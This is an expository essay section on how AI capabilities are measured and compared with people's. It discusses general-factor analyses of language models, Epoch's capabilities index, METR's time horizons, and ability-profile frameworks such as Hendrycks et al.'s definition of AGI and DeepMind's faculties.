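Anyone who blames the test conditions for a failure should name the condition responsible and predict what will happen if it is changed. Researchers can then make that change, give people equivalent conditions, and see whether the system succeeds. If it does, the original failure was not good evidence that the ability was missing. If it still fails, the failure counts as evidence until another specific explanation passes its own test. An untested explanation makes us less sure what the failure means, but it isn't enough to dismiss the failure.

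The change also must not supply the ability being tested. A calculator, for example, would be unfair in a test of mental arithmetic but fair in a test of budgeting. Two example sentences don't supply English grammar, so Lampinen's experiment is a good reason to dismiss the earlier result. OpenAI's memory settings for ARC-AGI-3 also meet this condition, because they let the model keep conclusions it had reached itself.

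Under this rule, the Tower of Hanoi failures count against the 2025 models' ability to carry out long procedures without help, but not against their knowledge of the method, since they could write the program. The failures on three-pair river crossings also count, because none of Lawsen's objections applies to them. These results don't establish what newer models can do, so those would have to be tested separately.

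It is sometimes unclear whether a change to the test conditions supplies the ability being tested. In one kind of analogy puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver has to say what MNO becomes. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Language models did as well as people on such puzzles, but their scores fell when researchers put the alphabet in a new order. Two researchers took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The researchers who ran the original study replied that the new version requires counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code.

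People have to count places too, but they can look back at the new alphabet as they go. A fairer test would show both people and models each letter's position beside it. If the models then did as well as people, counting would have been their problem. If they still did worse, counting would not explain the gap, and the result would be much better evidence that they are worse at analogies.

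## Attempts to place AI on one scale: the general factor and the time horizon

A fair test of analogies or nested sentences still measures only one ability. To compare systems as a whole, some researchers use the general factor, a single statistical variable from the study of human intelligence that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. Others measure each task by how long it takes a person, then find what length of task an AI can complete.

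### Spearman's factor and Thomson's alternative

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in different subjects and found that they were all positively correlated. Children who did well in classics, for example, tended to do well in mathematics too. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every collection of mental tests. Spearman proposed that performance on every test depends on one general ability, which he called *g*, and on a specific ability that matters only for that test.

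Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, estimates how strongly each test depends on a common variable. In the simplest version, a person's standardised score on test i is

zᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ.

Here λᵢ is the test's loading (its correlation with the factor), and eᵢ is everything that affects only that test, including error. If this model is right, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.63, and B and C at 0.56. The only positive loadings that fit are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for A, 64% for B and 49% for C, or about 65% on average.

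In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without a general ability. He supposed that the mind has a great many small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap. For example, if there are 100 equally important abilities, and test A uses 81 of them, B uses 64 and C uses 49, then A and B will have about 52 in common, which gives a correlation of 52/√(81 × 64), or 0.72. The other two correlations are 0.63 and 0.56, as before. Factor analysis would find the same loadings in both cases, so we can't use it to decide whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

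Factor analysis also uses only the differences between test-takers. If everyone had the same general ability, however great, no general factor would appear. A strong factor therefore shows that test-takers who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but not that any of them is very intelligent.

### The general factor in language models

Scores on different tests correlate even more strongly among language models than among people. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* and found a factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% typically in people. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence. Their tests were fairly similar to one another, which can make a factor look stronger, and they expected true general intelligence to appear on spatial tests as well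 as verbal ones.

In separate 2023 analyses, Ilić found one factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as an example of what can happen when tests aren't diverse enough to cover the relevant abilities.

Later results depend heavily on which tests are used. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used five well-known tests of mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten standard benchmarks, and *CogBattery* (2026) used cognitive tasks that psychologists have also given to people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used varied benchmarks created since 2023.

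| Study | Models | Variance captured by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | about 50% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | 39% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable. Some come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. If p tests all correlate with one another at r, the largest component accounts for [1 + (p − 1)r]/p of the total variance. With r at 0.5, that is 60% for five tests but 52.5% for twenty, so using fewer tests gives a higher figure at the same correlation.

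Kearns also points out that principal component analysis treats all the variation in scores as shared, including measurement error, while factor analysis separates out whatever affects only one test. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied both methods to the same scores. The largest component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, and the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the tests shared. Another factor accounted for 22% of the shared variance, so a dominant factor can still leave a good deal of it unexplained.

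### Why the factor may be inflated

The choice of models matters as much as the choice of tests. Most of these studies mix models of very different ages and sizes, and newer or larger models tend to do better at everything. Epoch AI notes that "models separated by years differ on almost any task". A study that mixed children of five and fifteen would have the same problem, because the older ones would be better at both arithmetic and throwing a ball. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people with others of the same age.

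To see how large the effect could be, suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of two parts. One part depends only on the release date and has a variance of 9. The other is a strength or weakness specific to that model and that test, with a variance of 1. The correlation between the two scores across all the models is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, even though there is no correlation among models released at the same time. In *CogBattery*, the largest component had a correlation of about 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so much of what it measured was size or something correlated with size.

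Many public models are also modified copies of a few base models. Ten versions of a strong model and ten of a weak one add twenty points to the data but little new information, and they can strengthen the correlations by adding points at both ends. *CogBattery* checked for this by averaging the models within each of 23 families. It still found two dimensions, as it had for the individual models, so similarity within families doesn't explain the whole pattern.

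Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, and a developer who collects more of it will probably raise scores in history, law and chemistry together. If the text includes questions from several benchmarks, scores on all of them will rise without any improvement in ability.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a dominant component. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. The contingent explanation resembles Thomson's, because both account for correlated scores without a general ability.

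After removing the largest component, Epoch found a little evidence for the contingent world in the next one, which was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which had apparently not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one ability determined performance on every task, we would expect more of the improvement to carry over.

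Knowing which world we live in would help us predict how AI will do on unfamiliar tasks. In the deep world, a model that improves on existing tests should also improve on tasks its developers never thought of, but in the contingent world it may not. Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general component. But outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for it.

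### Three models and a person

Even a perfect general factor among AI models need not apply to people. Suppose three models score (20, 40), (40, 60) and (60, 80) on two tests. Each model scores exactly 20 points higher on the second test, so a single number is enough to work out both of its scores. That number could be the average of the two, which is 30, 50 and 70 for the three models.

Suppose a person scores (90, 50). The person is far ahead of every model on the first test but halfway between the two weaker models on the second. The person's average is 70, the same as the best model's, but the person scores 30 points higher than that model on the first test and 30 points lower on the second.

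The weight given to each test doesn't affect how the three models rank, and either score is enough to predict the other. But the weights decide who is ahead when we compare the models with the person, as in the earlier two-task example. Adding the person to the three models also lowers the correlation between the two tests from 1 to about 0.28. A researcher who had tested only models couldn't have predicted this, because the models' scores don't show where a person would fall.

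The general factor in people can be matched to the one in models only if the tests are related to each other in the same way in both groups, and *CogBattery* found that they often aren't. Two measures of working memory had a correlation of 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models, although the scores were reliable. Another pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.44 in models and 0.06 in people. A test can therefore be a good indicator of general ability in one group and a poor one in the other.

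Jo and Wilson discuss a theory from education that replaces the single scale with a list of skills that a test-taker has or lacks. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires both addition and subtraction, so someone with only one of those skills would have to guess. Two systems could have the same number of skills but different ones, with no general answer to which is more capable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

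Epoch AI uses the correlations between benchmarks to give each model one overall score. Its index combines results from 41 benchmarks and lets researchers compare models from different years, even after the older benchmarks have become too easy.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the statistics. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, both on the same scale, and a model's expected score depends on how its capability compares with the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose an old model took benchmarks A and B, and a new model took B and C. Benchmark B then links the two models, and it also links A to C, although no model took both. With enough such links, Epoch can put every model and benchmark on one scale.

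The index's scale is a convention, like degrees Celsius. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale GPT-6 Astra scores 166, so it is 16 points above GPT-5, which is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it is unclear whether equal distances on the index mean equal improvements. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that they don't, and compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The distances depend on the statistical model's assumptions, so the index is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how fast AI is improving.

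The index summarises how AI models differ from one another, so it also doesn't measure how close AI is to people. In the example with three models and a person, the best model would rank first on such an index, but its rank wouldn't show the person's 30-point lead on the first test.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to complete tasks at which the AI has a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

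In the version METR used until May 2026, there were 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, and usually gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt affects less. Each AI then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

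ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(α/β). Suppose an AI has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. It would then succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 24 minutes, so the same AI can seem much more or less capable depending on the success rate we ask for.

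A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI, as Moravec's paradox might lead us to expect.

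Time horizons have grown quickly. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026 she had forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that forecast was much too low.

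In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow roughly tenfold in a year.

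### Measuring very long tasks

Time horizon estimates are least certain for the best models, because METR has few long tasks and has timed people on even fewer. When METR (2026) expanded its collection in January, 31 tasks were 8 hours or longer, but it had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November tasks extend the range, but as Faisal notes, most of their human times are estimates too.

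When a model succeeds on almost every task, there is little data for estimating the task length at which it would fail half the time, so the estimate depends more on the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its method that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons changed more, for example rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. METR averages only the successful ones, which leaves out people who would have needed much longer. An error that makes every task seem half as long as it is would halve every horizon without changing the doubling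 time. However, an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR's testers were stronger on the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and AI progress would look slower than it was.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether multiplying a task's length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. They reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks, using a method that let difficulty rise faster at some task lengths than at others. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons have still grown exponentially, but a straight line on METR's chart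 doesn't necessarily mean that capability has grown at a constant rate.

A time horizon is harder to measure when AI's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. In the study of workplace writing tasks discussed earlier, the success rate fell by only 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. At that rate, an error of one percentage point in the success rate would move the 50% horizon by about 42%. A time horizon is informative only where longer tasks are clearly harder for AI, which seems to be true of software but less true of ordinary written work.

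### Other kinds of work

METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model might manage a week of programming but only a few minutes of some other job. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR reports that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

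The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to say yet how fast the gap is closing.

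Records from AI companies suggest that the gap between AI's performance on tidy tasks and on everyday work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at 80% success for real work inside the companies with horizons he extrapolated from METR's data. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for real work were about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam argues that automatically scored tests select clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

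The direction of this difference is believable, and OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. The size is less certain, because Naam estimated the models' horizons from their scores on Epoch's index rather than using horizons METR had measured. The human times may also mean different things, because METR times people who are new to a project. If a task takes a newcomer two hours and an experienced employee 20 minutes, METR would use the two hours, while a company that timed its own staff would use the 20 minutes. An AI that completed the task would seem six times as capable on METR's scale.

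A horizon in hours also depends on the human baseline, which differs between benchmarks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons for a set of machine-learning tasks, using the time a median AI researcher would need without AI help. METR let people use AI on some of its tasks, which probably sped them up and so shortened the models' horizons.

The time horizon also doesn't score people. It ranks tasks by how long they take people, then places the AI on that ranking. A one-week horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do everything a person can do in a week, because METR's tasks don't include work such as looking after a child or repairing a roof.

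### Whether gap benchmarks predict other abilities

If a test on which people beat AI measures something general, models that do better on it should also do better on other tests. Most benchmarks show this pattern to some extent. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's rank in one subject predicts its rank in another fairly well. Including both old and new models probably raises these correlations.

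The evidence on the ARC puzzles is less favourable. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. Models that did better on ARC were not necessarily rated higher on LMArena. ARC scores also did not translate into reliable performance on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. Dhar and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop looking for a hidden property called intelligence and instead measure how well systems do across a wide range of tasks.

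This is a fair challenge to the idea that ARC measures general intelligence, but LMArena is a doubtful standard for judging ARC. People may vote for an answer because it is friendly or well organised, and a test of abstract reasoning wouldn't necessarily predict those votes. ARC-AGI-2 scores also couldn't correlate much with anything in the test's first months, because no leading model scored above 5%, and differences of a point or two among such low scores are mostly chance.

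A gap between people and AI on a benchmark doesn't show whether the ability behind it is general or narrow. Ordinary people beat the leading models on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, when it came out. In Epoch AI's analysis it had a weight of 0.27 on the general component, close to the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, so models that were good at science tended to be good at these questions too. VPCT, which asks where a ball in a picture will end up, is also much easier for people than it was for the models of 2025. But it was not among the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights on the general component, and a higher score on it lowered a model's Claudiness. VPCT scores seem to depend more on a particular ability, probably vision.

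A correlation between tests doesn't measure the size of the human lead either. Suppose a benchmark predicts models' other scores perfectly, and its makers then rewrite the questions so that every model scores 30 points lower while people score the same. The correlation would not change, because every model's score would fall by the same amount, but the human lead would grow by 30 points. ARC-AGI could be an excellent way to rank models and still be misleading about how far they are from people. It could also measure a real human advantage and be useless for ranking models, as ARC-AGI-3 was in March 2026, when all of them scored below 1%.

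The result also depends on which systems researchers include. Including a few specialized systems, like the 7-million-parameter puzzle solver, would weaken the correlation between ARC scores and other abilities, even if that correlation were strong among general-purpose models.

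## Ability profiles measured against the human population

If one number can't describe both a model and a person, researchers can score each kind of ability separately. The resulting set of scores, called an ability profile, keeps a strength in mathematics from hiding a weakness in vision, but researchers still have to decide which abilities to include and which tasks measure each one.

### The jagged frontier

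*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) popularised the idea that AI's abilities are uneven. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between work AI does well and work it does badly. Tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it.

Researchers ran an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, who worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in using it. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks on inventing and marketing a new shoe, which the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle well. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks than those without AI, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

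The other half did one task that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. They had to advise a company which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

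The experiment compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so it did not measure the gap between AI and people. It did show that using AI can improve people's performance on one task and worsen it on another. But, as with filtered tests, a task chosen because GPT-4 would fail it can't show how much of a consultant's work is beyond GPT-4's ability.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

A profile covers a list of abilities drawn up in advance, rather than a few contrasting tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as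 reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs, so a robot's clumsiness with laundry doesn't lower its score.

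Each of the ten abilities they kept is worth 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
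| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each score is a sum of smaller ones. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs. It got half marks for working out rules from examples, and none for a card-sorting game in which the player infers the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". It also got no marks for storing new long-term memories, such as an address the user mentioned earlier that day.

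According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, one strength of this method is that nobody can drop an ability from the list after seeing that a model is bad at it. The theory also predates the dispute about AGI, so nobody chose its abilities to make AI look good or bad. But Hendrycks and colleagues did choose how to adapt the tests and weight the results. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and mathematics each counted double, but 50% if the three kinds of memory did instead.

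The missing 43 points also don't measure a gap between GPT-5 and a group of people. A score of 100% means mastering everything on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from merely having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or the harder memory tests. Google DeepMind later complained in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that existing tests of progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

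### How an average hides a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead. An AI with full marks on nine abilities and none on long-term memory storage would score 90%, although it would have a kind of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Another remedy is to combine the scores differently. The minimum is simply the lowest of the ten. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Here are the results for several profiles, with each ability scored out of 100:

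| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30 | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| 100 on nine abilities, 0 on memory storage | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 on all ten abilities | 50 | 50 | 50 |

GPT-5 has a higher average than the system that scores 50 on everything, but a lower score on both of the other measures. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 would add only 3 points to its average but 54 to its geometric mean. The stricter measures also have a serious fault, because they give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, even though GPT-5 did at least as well on every ability and much better on several.

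Fourati (2025) sought a compromise in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He argued that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and rescored the same profiles, using a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57. His geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16 rather than 0 because he replaced the zero with one millionth of a perfect score. The result depends largely on that replacement value. For the profile in the table, one thousandth of a perfect score gives 31, one millionth gives 15 and one billionth gives 8.

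Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of rules, from the ordinary average to one even stricter than the geometric mean. It gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. In support, he notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support because a percentage on ARC-AGI-2 depends on how hard ARC Prize made the puzzles, so there is no reason for it to equal a percentage of general intelligence.

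Whether to use an average or a minimum may depend on the task. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that someone who forgets appointments can make up for it with careful planning, but excellent spatial reasoning won't help a driver who can't remember how to work the controls. Their formula can act as an average, a minimum, or something in between. Suppose a model exceeds what a task demands by 3 units on one ability and falls short by 1 on another. In a simple version of their model, a margin of m gives a success rate of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The average margin is 1, which predicts a 73% success rate, while the minimum is −1, which predicts 27%.

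### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind proposed a different list of ten "faculties" in March 2026. Eight are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require combining several of these.

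*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* sets out a procedure with three stages:

1. Test the AI on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that models can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks to the human sample described earlier, a representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of people whom the AI outperforms.

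This is a proposal, and its example profiles describe imaginary systems. Its results would come from comparison with real people, unlike the scores in *A Definition of AGI*. If an AI scored at the 95th percentile in reasoning and the 20th in social cognition, readers would know roughly what each figure meant.

Percentiles are still easy to misread. According to the paper, a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the abilities of at least half of the sample. It would outscore half of the people on each faculty, but not the same half each time. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median on all of them. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, a system exactly at the median on everything would outscore about 9% of people on all ten faculties, not 50%. Under the same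 assumptions, only about 9% of people would be above the median on everything, so this is a demanding standard for a person too.

The choice of tasks also matters within each faculty. DeepMind wants the tests to include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, as well as tasks at the limits of human ability. It doesn't say how many of each to include, although the mix would affect the percentiles.

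The two frameworks also differ on memory. Models can make up for a lack of long-term storage by keeping a long record of the conversation in their context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" that hides the weakness, and they expect it to fail on work that lasts days or weeks. DeepMind would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge only how well it keeps track of information. The same product could therefore score badly on memory under one framework and well under the other, much as GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on its harness.

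### Comparing abilities with what a question demands

Both frameworks still score an ability by how well a system does on a chosen set of tasks. ADeLe, the method of Zhou and colleagues, instead measures how demanding a question can become before the system starts to fail. It uses the 18 scales mentioned earlier. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Ten simple additions require no more mathematical ability than one, for example, but they give the solver more chances to make a mistake.

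GPT-4o follows written instructions to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of questions. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the researchers use the questions on which no other scale is rated higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level of natural science knowledge, fit a curve, and find the level at which the model would succeed half the time. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, that level was 4.3.

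Llama answered 62% of those questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of every level 5 question would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level, not on how many questions each level has. This removes one of the selection effects described earlier, but a test maker who kept only the level 3 questions that Llama had failed would still lower its measured ability.

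The profiles can also explain results that seem to conflict. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four tests meant to measure reasoning. Zhou and colleagues put its quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities at between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical question on the first test, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities. Questions on the last test, OlymMATH Hard, often require levels of 4 or 5. The third test, GPQA, requires less reasoning than the second but much more scientific knowledge, so the model scored lower on it.

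The researchers also tested whether the ratings could predict new scores, which is harder than explaining known ones. For each model, they trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. On tasks like those used in training, the program separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, and its probabilities were more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks not used in training, it did better than the alternatives, which included language models trained to make such predictions.

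When Microsoft announced the method in 2025, it reported that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. How impressive this is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time, and a method that is right 88% of the time makes two-fifths fewer mistakes.

### Levels defined by how many people succeed

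A level of 4.3 doesn't yet show how a model compares with people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes to fix this by tying each of the 18 scales to the world population. A question is at level L if one person in B^L would answer it correctly, so

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is a number chosen for the scale. With B = 10, level 1 means that one person in 10 succeeds, level 2 means one in 100 and level 3 means one in 1,000. A question that 2% of people can answer is at level 1.7.

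No one has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers collected results from existing tests, such as the international PISA tests of 15-year-olds, and asked language models to estimate how the world's population would have done. In one PISA question, students had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The researchers described the students to the models and asked them to estimate what share of people worldwide would answer correctly, taking into account age, schooling, health and how much adults forget.

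To check the method, the researchers gave the models the results of one group, such as women or the students of one country, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. The table compares their errors with those from simply assuming that everyone did as well as that group:

| Test | Average error of the language models | Average error of using the group's own score |
|---|---|---|
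| ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | 3 to 4 points | 7 points |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 12 to 16 points | 13 points |

The language models helped on ICAR but made little difference on TIMSS, where some did worse than the simple assumption. They also ranked the TIMSS questions by difficulty less accurately than the ICAR questions. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for another group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the whole world, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method worked best.

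Even small errors matter at the higher levels. If one person in 1,000 can answer a question, it belongs at level 3, but an estimate 3 percentage points too high would put the share at 3.1% and the question at about level 1.5. The check also used groups whose overall results were known, whereas the true figures for the world are unknown. On the ICAR puzzles, the five models' estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' actual scores by 17 to 34 points on average, so at least some of the estimates must be far from the true figures.

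The researchers also used these estimates to test ADeLe's original assumption that B is about 10 on every scale. They instead put B at about 32 for the amount of work in a question, 5 for knowledge and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. If B were 10, a question three levels higher should be solved by 1/1,000 as many people. The estimates put that fraction at about 1/130 for knowledge and 1/2 for spatial reasoning. If a model were at level 4 on both scales, far fewer people would therefore match its knowledge than its spatial reasoning. After adjusting the scales, the researchers found that current models score higher in knowledge than in other abilities.

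The researchers argue that including babies and people with dementia in the world population matters less than it seems. They compare their scale to the metre, which was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator but can measure any length. Once the scale exists, we can also place graduates or 15-year-olds on it and compare an AI with them. This is a good answer to the objection about who is included, but it doesn't address the errors in the estimates that set the scale.

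### Whether human categories fit AI

Psychologists derived their categories of ability from differences between people, and AI abilities may not fall into the same categories. Scores on two tests of working memory are correlated in people but barely correlated in language models, as described earlier, so a single score for "working memory" may describe a model badly even if it describes a person well. Zhou and colleagues say that working memory and processing speed are not very informative categories for AI. DeepMind also leaves speed out of its ten faculties, partly because speed depends on the hardware. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left out both working memory and speed, GPT-5 would have scored 62.5% instead of 57%.

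Human categories can also leave out abilities that AI has. DeepMind notes that language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, which no person can do. It expects AI to develop further abilities that its list doesn't cover. The same test may also measure different things in people and machines. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a model that does well on a test of understanding other minds because its training data contained similar questions. Such a model might fail in a new situation.

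One reply is that the objection matters less if the aim is only to compare AI with people. If AGI means matching an educated adult, the right list of abilities is what educated adults can do, however those abilities are organised inside the machine. I think this defence of the definition works, provided each score comes from enough different tasks. If a model's abilities within one category are unrelated, a few tasks can't stand in for the rest.

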